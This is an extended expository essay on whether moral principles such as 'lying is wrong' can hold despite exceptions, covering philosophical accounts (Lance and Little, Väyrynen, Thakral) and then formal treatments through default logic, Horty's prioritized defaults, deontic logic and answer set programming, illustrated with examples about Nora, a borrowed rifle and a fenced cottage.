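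The demand for an explanation deals with the crudest form of the triviality objection, but it is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Nora tells Paul the correct time. This is an exception to the absurd principle "telling the truth is wrong, ceteris paribus", and other factors explain why she does nothing wrong, since she harmed nobody and broke no confidence. If such explanations are good enough, the absurd principle passes the test. Pietroski could reply that an exception must result from *interference*, and that harming nobody does not interfere with anything. That seems right, but to distinguish interference from the mere absence of wrongdoing, we need to know why lies are usually wrong and true statements usually are not, and the truth condition leaves this out.

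Pietroski's account of regret does not fit the bluff either. He holds that a person acquires a prima facie obligation whenever the conditions of a moral law are met and, like Ross, that even someone who rightly breaks such an obligation has something to regret, but Nora has nothing to regret. Pietroski could add the absence of a game to the law's conditions. In a footnote, he raises the general question of how specific such conditions should be but does not answer it. If he added every condition of this kind, he would be back to the list of "unless" clauses.

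### Privileged conditions

The philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little want to allow that sometimes nothing counts against lying, while keeping a special connection between lying and wrongness. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge quote Lance and Little's worry that, if context decides everything, lying and killing are no more closely connected to wrongness than telling the truth is. In the right circumstances, even the colour of someone's shoelaces could be a reason for action, but nobody would give it the same moral standing as pain or promises.

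Lance and Little propose that lying counts towards wrongness in *privileged conditions*. Väyrynen gives the general form of their principles as

P(∀x)(Gx □→ Mx),

which means that, in privileged conditions, anything that was G would be M. One of their models is "fish eggs turn into fish". This would be true even if most fish eggs never became fish, because it describes what the eggs do in conditions that reveal their nature. In the same way, the principle about lying is true if lies count towards wrongness in the privileged conditions, however rare those conditions may be.

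A game of bluff is outside the privileged conditions. As Väyrynen reports their view, Lance and Little think that lying in Diplomacy is not wrong at all, because the players agreed to it in circumstances where lying counted against an act as it usually does. Nora and Paul could not have set up their game if they had been bluffing when they agreed on the rules. Someone who knows that conditions are privileged can infer that an act's being a lie counts against it. Otherwise she has to work out how the situation departs from those conditions and what difference that makes.

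Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, argues that Lance and Little give no good reason to believe that ceteris paribus moral principles are true. He finds two meanings of "privileged conditions" in their work. In one sense, they are conditions that reveal a thing's nature. Tsu objects that lying has no nature of the required kind. Every lie has a liar, a motive, a hearer and consequences, and any of these can change its moral status. In a Taiwanese card game called "Bluffing", for example, nothing counts morally against lying. A biologist can raise fish eggs in a laboratory, away from predators and poisons, but nobody can separate lying from its context in a similar way.

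On the other meaning, privileged conditions are those in which a thing has the property in question. "In privileged conditions, lying is wrong" then means that lying is wrong where it is wrong, so the triviality objection applies again. Lance and Little answer that people with a practical grasp of a concept can recognise the conditions independently. People who understand matches, for example, know when striking one is hopeless.

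Tsu uses one of Lance and Little's own examples to argue against this answer. The inhabitants of watery Atlantis can light matches only when they travel to somewhere like the Australian outback. They may regard the outback as privileged because matches work properly there. But they would behave the same way if they regarded Atlantis as privileged and the outback as an odd place where matches catch fire. Tsu concludes that someone could equally well privilege the conditions in which lying is right, and "in privileged conditions, lying is wrong" would then be false.

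Tsu's argument about the nature of lying is not very strong. His card game is a counterexample to the claim that lying counts against an act in every context, and he quotes a passage in which Lance and Little describe lying as always wrong-making. But if Väyrynen is right about how they treat Diplomacy, they do not hold that claim in the form the card game refutes. The comparison with the laboratory also proves little. Fish eggs in a tank still need water and oxygen, so the biologist has removed only the parts of the context that interfere. A philosopher can likewise describe a lie with a liar, a motive and a hearer but no game, threat or consent.

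The argument from Atlantis is better, although Tsu draws too strong a conclusion from it. If a person privileges different conditions, the sentence "in privileged conditions, lying is wrong" changes its meaning, and if the new claim is false, that is no evidence against the old one. Tsu does show that behaviour alone cannot justify the choice of conditions, but other facts might. Players of a game of bluff need sincere talk to agree on the rules, whereas sincere talk does not depend on such games. This is a reason to treat sincere talk, rather than the game, as the standard case. According to Väyrynen, however, Lance and Little do not explain why particular conditions are privileged for a feature, and take this as a basic fact about the feature.

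### Principles that refer to their own basis

Väyrynen thinks that the explanation can go further. If the fact that an act is a lie is a reason against it, we can ask why it is a reason. Väyrynen calls the property that answers this question the *normative basis* of the reason. A *hedged principle* refers to this property without identifying it. The principle about lying becomes:

That an act is a lie is always a reason against it, provided that the act has the property that makes lies objectionable.

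A lie is a *permissible exception* when, and because, it lacks that property.

Different moral theories can put different properties in this role. Väyrynen uses two deliberately simple examples. If lies are objectionable because they undermine useful practices such as trusting people's word, Nora's bluff is an exception as long as it does not make people less trusting outside the game. If lies are objectionable because the hearer is owed the truth, the bluff is an exception because Paul agreed to a game in which he is not owed it. The two theories differ when somebody lies to a dying man and no one else will ever know. That lie does not weaken any practice of trust, but the man may still be owed the truth. People who disagree about this case can accept the same hedged principle but differ about its basis.

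The hedged principle is true only if a single property makes lies objectionable. If none does, the phrase "the property that makes lies objectionable" refers to nothing, and the principle is false or has no truth value. This answers the triviality objection. "Telling the truth is wrong" fails the test because no property makes true statements objectionable simply as true statements. Väyrynen's account also supplies what Pietroski's truth condition lacked. The players' agreement interferes with the wrongness of lying because it removes what makes lies objectionable, whereas there was no such property to remove when Nora told Paul the time.

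As with promises in the besieged city, how common the exceptions are makes no difference. Väyrynen points out that even if most killings were in necessary self-defence, the principle that killing is wrong would still explain why the others are wrong. His account also allows defeaters to be defeated themselves. A promise made under threat usually gives no reason to keep it. But a threat used to make a would-be invader promise to stay at home may have been just, and his promise may bind him.

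One cannot conclude anything about the case from "this is a lie" without some view about the basis. If the lie has the relevant property, one may conclude that there is a reason against it or, on the overall reading of the principle, that it is wrong. This view can be quite vague. Väyrynen points out that a person may be unsure why freedom of expression matters and still know enough to see that the government should not suppress open discussion of public policy. Her judgments become more reliable as she understands the basis better.

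One objection is that only the basis counts against the act. If lies are wrong because they betray trust, betrayal seems to be what is wrong, and "lying is wrong" looks false. Väyrynen accepts that some hedged principles are false for this reason. But the fact that an act is a lie can still be a *derivative* reason against it, if lying is a way of doing something we have a more basic reason not to do. Similarly, if you would waste a year in a town, that is a reason not to move back there, because wasting a year would harm you.

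Another objection is that different lies may be wrong for different reasons, so that no single property explains why lying is wrong. Väyrynen discusses a parallel case in which some promises bind because it would be irrational to abandon one's own commitment, and others because the promisee has a right to performance. He replies that "promises ought to be kept" would then express two principles, each with its own basis. But if philosophers can introduce another principle whenever they find another basis, the requirement of a single basis no longer excludes much. Väyrynen also allows that the basis itself may have exceptions, since a person might deserve to be deceived even though the lie undermines his autonomy. Such an exception also needs an explanation, which the hedged principle does not provide.

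### Moral principles as generics

In *Moral principles as generics*, Thakral compares "lying is wrong" with sentences such as "tigers are striped", which linguists call *generics*. Generics express general claims without a word like "all" or "most". They can be true even though some instances do not fit, and they do not specify how many must. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although only female ducks of reproductive age lay them. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true, although only about one tick in a hundred is infected. People reject "books are paperbacks", even though most books are.

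Thakral argues that moral principles have the same two features. "Stealing is wrong" does not answer the question of how many acts of stealing are wrong, as "most of them" would. He also uses a standard test for generics, which is whether adding an adverb such as "usually" changes the meaning much. "Stealing is usually wrong" sounds close to "stealing is wrong". Thakral treats the test as only suggestive, since it fails for weak generics like the one about ticks. The test is also awkward for his purposes, because if adding "usually" hardly changes a principle's meaning, the principle seems to convey something about how common the wrong cases are.

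On this view, "lying is wrong" can still be true despite Nora's bluff, for the same reason that "tigers are striped" can still be true despite an unstriped tiger. What makes the principle true is less clear, because there is no agreed theory of what makes any generic true. Thakral does not endorse one, but he finds promise in Adam Lerner and Sarah-Jane Leslie's suggestion that moral generics express *characteristic* properties. Lying and wrongness would then have a causal and explanatory connection, which is close to what Väyrynen requires.

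Where Thakral departs from the other accounts is on inference. Most philosophers who accept that moral principles have exceptions still think that a principle gives defeasible support to a conclusion about a particular case. Thakral denies even this. He compares the following arguments:

- Frogs jump, and Kermit is a frog, so Kermit jumps.
- Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus, and Buzzy is a mosquito, so Buzzy carries West Nile virus.

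The arguments about Kermit and Buzzy have the same form, but only the one about Kermit seems reasonable. Thakral's explanation is that we know, or think we know, that most frogs jump and that few mosquitoes carry the virus. This knowledge supports the conclusion about Kermit, and the generic adds no further support. Without it, we would not be entitled to either conclusion. By the same reasoning, "lying is wrong" and "Nora lied" do not together justify even the provisional conclusion that Nora did wrong.

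People do feel that such a conclusion is justified. Thakral attributes this to a known psychological effect, in which people who accept a generic tend to move towards accepting the corresponding universal statement. He still thinks moral principles are useful, because they can explain why a particular theft was wrong. Children may also need them to acquire moral knowledge, since they master generics before words like "all" and "most".

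Suppose a hundred people are playing the board game Diplomacy in a hall, where nearly every lie is a move in the game. A visitor who overhears a lie and knows nothing else about it should not conclude, even provisionally, that the speaker did wrong, although "lying is wrong" is as true in the hall as anywhere else. This seems to support Thakral. But a defender of defeasible inference can reply that the principle would support that conclusion if she knew only that someone had lied, and that her knowledge of where she is undercuts this support.

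The disagreement is then about a person who knows nothing about the setting. Thakral thinks she needs some idea of how many lies are wrong. That is a reasonable requirement for frogs, because whether Kermit jumps is a question of fact and frequencies are evidence about it. It is less clearly reasonable for morals, where a presumption can be about who owes a justification. If Paul learns only that Nora lied to him, he is entitled to an explanation from her, however many lies are innocent, but that does not entitle him to believe that she did wrong.

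### How a defeasible principle can fail

A single lie that isn't wrong refutes the strict universal rule, and a single lie with nothing against it refutes Ross's contributory version. On accounts that allow exceptions at both levels, even a thousand such lies would not refute the principle. But a defeasible principle can still be false. Thakral's example, taken from Lerner and Leslie, is "Sexual acts outside of religiously consecrated marriage are wrong."

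Most people in secular societies would find nothing wrong with two unmarried adults willingly sleeping together without deceiving or harming anyone. A defender of the principle might call the couple an exception and cite their consent, just as Nora can cite Paul's agreement to the game.

The two cases differ in why the act becomes wrong when we remove the agreement or consent. Without the agreement to play, Nora's announcement is an ordinary lie, and it is wrong for that reason. Without the couple's consent, the act is also wrong, but it would be just as wrong between people who had married in church, so the lack of consent explains the wrongness and the lack of a religious marriage adds nothing. The same is true if one of the two is betraying a partner, since it would be a betrayal whether or not a priest had married them. The lack of a religious marriage therefore has no connection to wrongness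 that consent could interrupt. In Väyrynen's terms, the principle has no normative basis. Lerner and Leslie conclude that the couples who do not fit the generic are evidence against it rather than exceptions to it.

A believer may answer that such acts are wrong because God has forbidden them. If so, the principle does have a basis, and the willing couple is doing wrong in a way that secular people fail to recognise. To refute the principle, a critic would have to argue that there is no such command, or that a command could not make the act wrong. More examples of happy unmarried couples would not settle either point.

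## How default logic draws and withdraws moral conclusions

Thakral doubts that "lying is wrong" gives even provisional support to the conclusion that a particular lie is wrong. Programmers can't wait for philosophers to settle this, because a program has to produce a conclusion. In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published default logic, which keeps all of classical logic and adds rules of inference that allow for exceptions. He was writing about reasoning in general, but Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, say it is commonly understood that ethical rules are default rules, because they tolerate exceptions.

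### A borrowed rifle

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates objects to the idea that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. He says that if a friend lends someone weapons and then goes mad, the borrower ought not to give them back.

Suppose Nora has borrowed a hunting rifle from her neighbour Karl, who now wants it back. Let b stand for "Nora has borrowed Karl's rifle", v for "Karl is violent" and r for "Nora returns the rifle". If Nora concludes r from her rules, she ought to return the rifle, and if she concludes ¬r, she ought not to.

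A default in Reiter's logic has a *prerequisite*, one or more *justifications* and a conclusion. Nora's rule about borrowed things could be

b : ¬v / r.

She must accept the prerequisite b, but the justification ¬v only has to be consistent with what she accepts, so she need not show that Karl is not violent. She could conclude nothing from the strict rule "return what you have borrowed unless the owner is violent" until she had shown this.

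A *default theory* is a pair (F, D), where F is a set of facts and D is a set of defaults. Saying what follows from a theory is harder, because one default may produce a conclusion that contradicts the justification of another default already used. Reiter's solution was to test every justification against the finished set of conclusions. One guesses a set, works out what the theory yields if the guess is right, and keeps the guess only if the two sets match.

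*Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* gives the exact definition. For any set of sentences S, let G(S) be the smallest set G that meets three conditions:

1. G contains F.
2. G contains everything that follows from G in classical logic.
3. For every default A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C in D, if A is in G and none of ¬B₁, …, ¬Bₙ is in S, then C is in G.

A set E is an *extension* of the theory if it is a fixed point of G, meaning that E = G(E). Answer set programming later applied the same idea to logic programs.

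Nora's theory is small enough to work out by hand. Th(X) denotes everything that follows from X in classical logic. We first assume that F = {b}.

- If the guess is Th({b}), it does not contain v, so the default applies and G yields Th({b, r}). The two sets differ, so the guess is not an extension.
- If the guess is Th({b, r}), it does not contain v either, so G again yields Th({b, r}). The two sets are the same, so this is an extension.

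It is also the only one. Any other guess without v yields Th({b, r}) too, and any guess with v yields Th({b}), which does not contain v. So Nora ought to return the rifle.

Then Nora learns that Karl has been threatening to shoot the postman, so F = {b, v}. Every extension must contain the facts, including v, which contradicts the default's justification, ¬v. The default therefore cannot apply, and the only extension is Th({b, v}). Nora has kept all her premises, but she no longer concludes r.

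The new extension does not contain ¬r either. In this theory Karl's violence is only an undercutting defeater. To conclude that she ought to keep the rifle, Nora needs another default, such as v : ¬r / ¬r.

The word "smallest" in the definition rules out conclusions that support only each other. Suppose that Nora's rules also include "if she ought not to return the rifle, Karl is normally violent", and that F is again {b}. She might then argue that Karl is violent because she ought not to return the rifle, and that she ought not to return it because he is violent. The smallest set contains neither claim, because neither can be derived from F without first assuming the other.

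Some theories have no extension. Suppose a man is drowning, and the rules are that Ann should help unless Ben should, Ben should unless Cleo should, and Cleo should unless Ann should. If Ann should help, Cleo is excused, so Ben should help, and then Ann is excused. If Ann is excused, Cleo should help, so Ben is excused, and then Ann should help. Either assumption about Ann leads to its opposite, so these rules have no extension. Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* lists three possible responses, which are to restrict the rules so that such cycles cannot arise, to generalize the definition of an extension, or to live with the problem. Living with it would leave unsettled who should help the drowning man.

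### Two duties and two extensions

The default b : ¬v / r mentions violence, so its author must have thought of violence in advance. This is the old problem of listing every "unless". A *normal* default avoids it by using its own conclusion as its only justification. Nora could have two of these:

Return: b : r / r
Withhold: v : ¬r / ¬r

Neither rule mentions the other. Reiter proved that a theory whose defaults are all normal has at least one extension, but it may have several. When F = {b, v}, Nora's theory has two, Th({b, v, r}) and Th({b, v, ¬r}), because whichever default she applies first makes the other inapplicable. The textbook example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so one extension contains the conclusion that he is a pacifist and the other contains the conclusion that he is not.

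A *cautious* reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, which can take a long time to work out for a large theory. A *bold* reasoner chooses one extension and accepts all of it. If Nora is cautious, she concludes nothing about whether to return the rifle. This resembles Pollock's advice to form no belief when two reliable people disagree about the rain. But Nora can't suspend action in the same way, because if she does nothing, the rifle stays in her cupboard. Keeping the rifle is right here, but a machine that acted only on cautious conclusions would also keep a borrowed inhaler while its owner was having an asthma attack, if two rules conflicted over returning it. If Nora is bold, she may choose the extension in which she hands the rifle to a man who is threatening to shoot someone.

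Both policies do better when the duties are equally important. Suppose Nora has promised to meet Paul at five and to drive her sister to the station at the same time. In one extension she meets Paul, and in the other she drives her sister. Both extensions contain the statement that she does one or the other, so a cautious Nora concludes that she may not go to the cinema instead, but she still has to choose between Paul and her sister. A bold Nora picks one extension and has a complete plan. Horty considers this kind of choice sensible but hard to describe as a relation between premises and conclusions, since two people with the same premises may choose differently.

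One could also accept everything that appears in at least one extension. Applied to beliefs, this policy implies that Nixon is both a pacifist and not a pacifist, which Horty calls crazy. Applied to duties, it implies that Nora ought to meet Paul and also ought to drive her sister, although she can't do both. Many people would describe a moral dilemma this way. In a 2012 book, Horty develops two deontic logics, each meant to capture a different intuition about moral conflict.

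The conclusion that Nora keeps one promise or the other is a *floating conclusion*, which every extension supports but through different arguments. Most writers accept such conclusions. Horty objects with an example. A man's elderly parents have half a million dollars each, and he wants to put down a deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit if he can't pay the balance later. His brother says that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister says that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. On either account the man inherits half a million dollars, but the accounts contradict each other, so he has reason to fear that both are wrong.

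But floating conclusions sometimes seem perfectly good. Horty reports an example from the logician Henry Prakken about someone born in Holland with a Norwegian name, who probably skates whether he is Dutch or Norwegian. Horty leaves open how to tell the good cases from the bad ones. Nora's two promises look like a good case, because she does not doubt that she made both. If she had heard of two conflicting duties from two unreliable advisers, her position would be more like that of the man with the yacht.

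### Ranking the defaults

Nora's trouble with the rifle is that her theory treats Return and Withhold as equals. Horty adds an ordering, in which Return < Withhold means that Withhold is the stronger default. He writes a normal default as X → Y, with premise X and conclusion Y, and calls any set of defaults from the theory a *scenario*. Given a scenario, a default is *binding* if it meets these conditions:

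- The facts and the scenario's conclusions together imply its premise. Horty calls such a default *triggered*.
- The facts and the scenario's conclusions together do not imply the negation of its conclusion.
- No stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion.

A scenario is *stable* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. The stable scenarios that also meet a condition against circular support are the ones that produce extensions.

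With Return < Withhold and F = {b, v}, there are four scenarios. The empty scenario fails because it leaves out Withhold, which is binding. The scenario with only Return fails because Withhold is triggered, conflicts with Return and is stronger. The scenario with both defaults contradicts itself. Only the scenario with Withhold alone is stable, so it gives the only extension, in which Nora ought not to return the rifle.

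Horty developed this logic into a theory of reasons in a 2007 paper and a later book, both called *Reasons as Defaults*, and has also used defaults to describe how precedents bind courts. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014) starts from everyday reasons. A restaurant's new chef is a reason to eat there, and tracks in the yard are a reason to think that raccoons have visited. In Horty's theory, a reason is the premise of a triggered default, so the loan is still a reason for Nora to return the rifle even though Withhold defeats Return. This fits Ross's view that an outweighed duty keeps some force. Nora should explain herself to Karl and give the rifle back once he is no longer dangerous. The extension does not record this remaining duty, so finding it requires checking which defaults were triggered.

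The ranking may come from specificity, reliability, authority or the agent's own reasoning. To allow for such reasoning, Horty lets defaults have priorities as their conclusions. Suppose that a police leaflet says that danger to life matters more than property, while Nora's grandfather says that a loan is sacred. She then has three more defaults:

Leaflet: the police say so → Return < Withhold
Grandfather: he says so → Withhold < Return
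Expertise: the police know more about violent gun owners → Grandfather < Leaflet

Two axioms make priority asymmetric and transitive, so Nora can't accept both of the first two conclusions. A scenario now has to be stable under the priority ordering it supports. The only stable scenario contains Withhold, Leaflet and Expertise. If Nora drops Expertise, there are again two extensions, one in which she follows the leaflet and keeps the rifle, and one in which she follows her grandfather and returns it. An argument for one priority may thus depend on another priority, and Nora eventually has to accept one she has no further argument for.

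### Reasons that drop out

Sometimes a reason does not lose to a stronger reason but drops out of consideration. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls a reason to disregard other reasons an *exclusionary reason*. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give the boy a good education (e), but choosing it would undermine public education (u). Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. Horty represents exclusion with a predicate, Out, and stipulates that a default which is Out can't be triggered. In a simplified form, Colin's defaults are

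Schooling: e → s
Solidarity: u → ¬s
Pledge: n → Out(Solidarity)

where s means that Colin sends his son to the school and n means that Solidarity has nothing to do with his son's welfare.

Without Pledge, Colin has two extensions, one for each decision. Adding Pledge lets him conclude that Solidarity is excluded, so it is no longer triggered and nothing opposes Schooling. The only extension then contains s, so Colin ought to send his son to the school. Exclusion differs from outweighing in that the result would be the same even if he thought Solidarity much the stronger reason, because only a triggered default can defeat another.

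Exclusion also lets us work out the three stages of Nora's walk to the café. As before, p stands for the promise, m for keeping it, i for the injured stranger and a for the ambulance crew. Her defaults are Coffee (p → m), Rescue (i → ¬m) and Relief (a → Out(Rescue)), with Coffee < Rescue.

| Time | Facts | Defaults in the stable scenario | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:30 | p | Coffee | m |
| 4:40 | p, i | Rescue | ¬m |
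| 4:50 | p, i, a | Coffee, Relief | m |

Some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy and Mark Schroeder, treat exclusion as an extreme case of lowering a reason's weight. Horty once developed a formal theory in which a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. He now points out that on any such theory, excluding a reason also excludes every weaker reason. Suppose that a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain, even though the captain ranks below the major. But if the three are mathematicians, and the most reliable says that the second is too unreliable to trust, we should disregard the least reliable one too. Horty therefore keeps exclusion separate from priority and lets the user add a rule excluding weaker reasons where appropriate.

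On Horty's account, a weaker default can also exclude a stronger one. Pollock rejects this for beliefs, and it would be odd in an army, where a captain can't cancel a major's order. Horty tentatively suggests protecting the major's order by adding to its conclusion that the order is not excluded. Anyone using the logic then has to know which reasons need protection.

Philosophers also disagree about what an exclusionary reason forbids. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, distinguishes a reason not to be *motivated* by certain considerations, which is how Raz describes an exclusionary reason, from a reason not to *consider* them, a view some of Raz's critics also attribute to him. On the first reading, Colin may think about public education as long as it does not move him. The predicate Out does not distinguish the two, since it only stops a default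 from affecting the conclusion. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that excluding moral reasons is hard to reconcile with an attractive account of moral motivation, and that outweighing and disabling can explain most of what exclusion is meant to explain. Colin's case gives this objection some support, because a promise to his family does not seem to make the harm to other people's children irrelevant.

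### Rules that a non-monotonic logic should keep

In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor look for the rules that "if A, normally B" should obey even without monotony. This conditional can be written as A ⇝ B. In default logic with cautious reasoning, A ⇝ B means that B is in every extension once A is added to the facts.

| Rule | What it requires | In default logic |
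|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇝ A | holds |
| Left logical equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent and A ⇝ C, then B ⇝ C | holds |
| Right weakening | If A ⇝ B and B logically implies C, then A ⇝ C | holds |
| Cut | If A ⇝ B and A ∧ B ⇝ C, then A ⇝ C | holds |
| Cautious monotony | If A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C, then A ∧ B ⇝ C | can fail |
| Or | If A ⇝ C and B ⇝ C, then A ∨ B ⇝ C | can fail |

Kraus and colleagues regard the first five as the minimum for calling a system a logic, although they admit that this may only be because they know nothing interesting about weaker systems. They reject contraposition, which would turn "if Nora has borrowed something, she normally ought to return it" into "if Nora ought not to return something, she normally has not borrowed it". Contraposition fails for Karl's rifle, which Nora ought not to return even though she borrowed it.

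Some of the rules in the table are not obviously right for moral reasoning. By right weakening, if Nora ought to return the rifle, she ought to return it or throw it in the river. Logicians call this Ross's paradox, after the Danish jurist Alf Ross, not W. D. Ross. Cut works only if a conclusion is as secure as the premises it came from, which fails if "normally" means "with a probability above 90 per cent". Suppose that 92 per cent of people who make threats are dangerous, and that withholding a weapon is right in 92 per cent of the dangerous cases and never right in the others. Then withholding it is right in only about 85 per cent of cases where someone makes threats.

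Nora's dealings with Karl also illustrate cautious monotony. She concludes from his violence that she ought to keep the rifle, and she expects him to be angry when she does. When he turns out to be angry, she should still conclude that she ought to keep it. Kraus and colleagues explain such rules with models that rank situations by how normal they are. In these models, A ⇝ B holds if B is true in all the most normal situations where A is true. If Karl is angry in all the most normal situations where he is violent, then adding the premise that he is angry does not change which situations are the most normal.

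Default logic can get this example wrong. Leave the loan aside and suppose that Nora has these normal defaults:

Withhold: if Karl is violent, do not return the rifle.
Anger: if Nora is not to return the rifle, Karl will be angry.
Appease: if Karl is angry, return the rifle.

If the only fact is that Karl is violent, Nora applies Withhold and then Anger. Appease can't apply, because returning the rifle is inconsistent with what she has already concluded. There is one extension, in which she keeps the rifle and Karl is angry. If Karl then becomes angry, as Nora expected, and she adds this to the facts, she can still start with Withhold, but she can also start with Appease, which blocks Withhold. There are now two extensions, so a cautious Nora no longer concludes that she ought to keep the rifle.

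*Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2004) sketches a proof that default logic satisfies cut, and the proof helps explain this failure. If every extension already contains a conclusion, adding that conclusion to the facts leaves all the old extensions in place. A cautious reasoner therefore gains no new conclusions, which is what cut requires. But the addition can create new extensions, so she may lose old conclusions. According to Kraus and colleagues, the logician David Makinson showed that this can happen even when all the defaults are normal. Nora could repair her theory by ranking Withhold above Appease, but she would have had no warning that she needed to, because the theory had only one extension until Karl became angry.

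The last rule in the table, Or, fails for a simpler reason. Suppose Nora has one default for withholding the rifle if Karl is drunk and another for withholding it if he is in a rage. She hears enough through the wall to know that he is one or the other, but not which. She can't derive either prerequisite, so neither default applies and she has no ground for keeping the rifle, though any sensible person would keep it. Kraus and colleagues discuss reading A ⇝ B as "B is a sensible thing to suppose if A is all one knows", which would make such a failure acceptable. They answer that the reference to knowledge should then be explicit. Nora's rules are about Karl's condition, not what she knows of it, so that reading doesn't justify the failure in her case.

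### What the user has to supply

The conclusions in these examples all depend on defaults that someone wrote. Default logic would treat "if a statement is true, it is normally wrong to make it" the same way as "if a statement is a lie, it is normally wrong to make it", because the theory doesn't include Väyrynen's normative basis, which would distinguish the two. The user also has to decide which rules have no exceptions and write those among the facts. Kraus and colleagues observe that a normal default can't rule anything out completely, because its conclusion would have to be a contradiction, which is never consistent with anything.

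The user also has to supply the priorities, or at least the ones on which the others rest. Nora's judgment that a threatened life matters more than a neighbour's property settles the case of the rifle. The logic ensures that she applies this judgment consistently, but it would do the same for someone who ranked the two the other way round.

Establishing the facts may be the hardest part. Before Nora can write v, she must decide whether Karl's threats were serious or only bad temper. If she never hears about them, or takes care not to, she will conclude that she ought to return the rifle. The theory doesn't specify how thoroughly she should check the facts before she relies on a default.

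She must also be careful when recording what she actually does. Suppose Karl is peaceful, and Nora keeps the rifle because she is too lazy to walk next door. If she adds ¬r to the facts, Return can no longer apply, and the only extension contains no duty to return the rifle. The theory then treats her violation as an exception. She can avoid this by using one symbol for returning the rifle and another for the duty to return it.

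## Logic programs with exceptions and the lie to the murderer

Nora's default theory used the same symbol for returning the rifle and for the duty to return it, so it treated a neglected duty as a cancelled one. Deontic logic avoids this by marking duties with the symbol O, but its standard version does not allow duties to conflict and handles broken duties badly. Several researchers in machine ethics have therefore used answer set programming, a practical descendant of default logic, and some have tried it on the lie to a murderer, Kant's most famous hard case.

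### The minor who kills

In standard deontic logic, some possible worlds count as acceptable, and p is obligatory, written O(p), if p holds in all of them. Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, state the axiom that distinguishes this logic from a weaker one: if p is obligatory, then p is permitted, meaning that p holds in at least one acceptable world. The axiom guarantees that some world satisfies all the norms, so nobody can have a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, because no world contains both. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* points out that this agrees with Kant, who wrote that a collision of duties is "not even conceivable".

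However, laws do seem to conflict. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, imagines one statute that requires courts to punish intentional killers and another that forbids them to punish minors. A minor then kills someone intentionally. Let p stand for "the court punishes her" and q for any statement, such as "the court burns down the town hall". If we drop the axiom to allow the conflict, we can argue as follows.

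1. O(p), by the first statute.
2. O(¬p), by the second statute.
3. O(p ∧ ¬p), from 1 and 2, because if each of two things ought to be, then both ought to be.
4. O(q), from 3, because a contradiction implies everything, and whatever follows from what ought to be also ought to be.

So the court ought to burn down the town hall. Logicians call this result *deontic explosion*.

Weakening one of the principles behind steps 3 and 4 can stop the explosion. For example, a logic may combine two duties only if it is possible to fulfil both, or may draw consequences from a duty only if the act is also permitted. Wright agrees that such repairs work but thinks they miss the point. If punishment always means prison, a logic with the second repair still implies that the court ought to punish the girl and ought not to, but it blocks any conclusion about prison. Other logicians give up the principle that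 a contradiction implies everything, but most of their systems lose arguments that people need. For example, many can't derive that Smith ought to do alternative service from the premises that he ought to fight or do alternative service and that he ought not to fight.

Wright wants a conflict to lead to more reasoning. A court could limit the homicide statute to adults, or it could exclude intentional killers from the protection for minors. A useful logic would show both options and their consequences, and the court would choose.

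### A fence in the woods and a fence by the sea

The second failure concerns broken duties. The logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised the cottage regulation with the white fence, and their example also has a rule about the seaside:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Suppose Nora owns a cottage in the woods and puts up a fence. She has broken the first rule, and the second rule specifies the next best thing she can do. If her cottage were by the sea, the first rule would not apply, so putting up the fence would not break it.

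Let f stand for "there is a fence" and w for "there is a white fence". In standard deontic logic, the first rule is O(¬f) and the second could be f → O(w). If Nora has a fence, the second rule gives O(w). A white fence is a fence, so O(f) follows, which contradicts O(¬f). The logic therefore implies that nobody subject to both rules has a fence, even though the second rule is meant only for people who have one.

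We could write the second rule as O(f → w) instead. This removes the contradiction, but the rule then adds nothing, because it already follows from the ban. In a world without fences, it is trivially true that any fence is white, and just as true that any fence is purple. Furbach and Schon prefer the first form for conditional norms in general because the second has severe disadvantages, but neither form works for the cottage.

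The second rule can't be an exception to the first either, because Nora's fence would then cancel the ban it breaks. Specificity can't distinguish a fence, which violates the ban, from a seaside location, which lifts it, because "there is a fence" and "the cottage is by the sea" both make a rule more specific than the ban.

### Negation as failure and the reduct

An answer set program is a list of rules of the form

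```
a :- b1, ..., bm, not c1, ..., not cn.
```

This means that we can conclude a if b1 to bm all hold and none of c1 to cn can be derived. The part before ":-" is the *head* and the part after it is the *body*. A rule without a body is a *fact*. A rule without a head is a *constraint*, which excludes any set of conclusions that satisfies its body.

The word "not" expresses *negation as failure*, which treats a statement the program can't derive as false when applying the rule. Programmers write ordinary negation with a minus sign. A rule containing "-murderer" applies only if the program can derive that the visitor is not a murderer, while one containing "not murderer" applies unless the program can derive that he is one.

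As with Reiter's extensions, we find the answer sets by guessing and checking.

1. Guess a consistent set of conclusions S.
2. Delete every rule whose body contains "not c" for some c in S.
3. Delete the remaining "not" parts from the other rules. What is left is the *reduct*, which contains no negation as failure.
4. Work out everything that follows from the reduct. If the result is exactly S, then S is an *answer set*.

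Programs called solvers do this automatically. A logic program may have one answer set, several or none. Furbach and Schon doubt that people can easily understand such constructions. They may be right, but a person can read the rules without the construction, and Dyoub and colleagues recommend logic programming for machine ethics largely because people can understand the rules.

The cottage regulation is easy to write in this form:

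```
ban     :- cottage, not seaside.
paint   :- fence.
offence :- ban, fence.
cottage.  fence.
```

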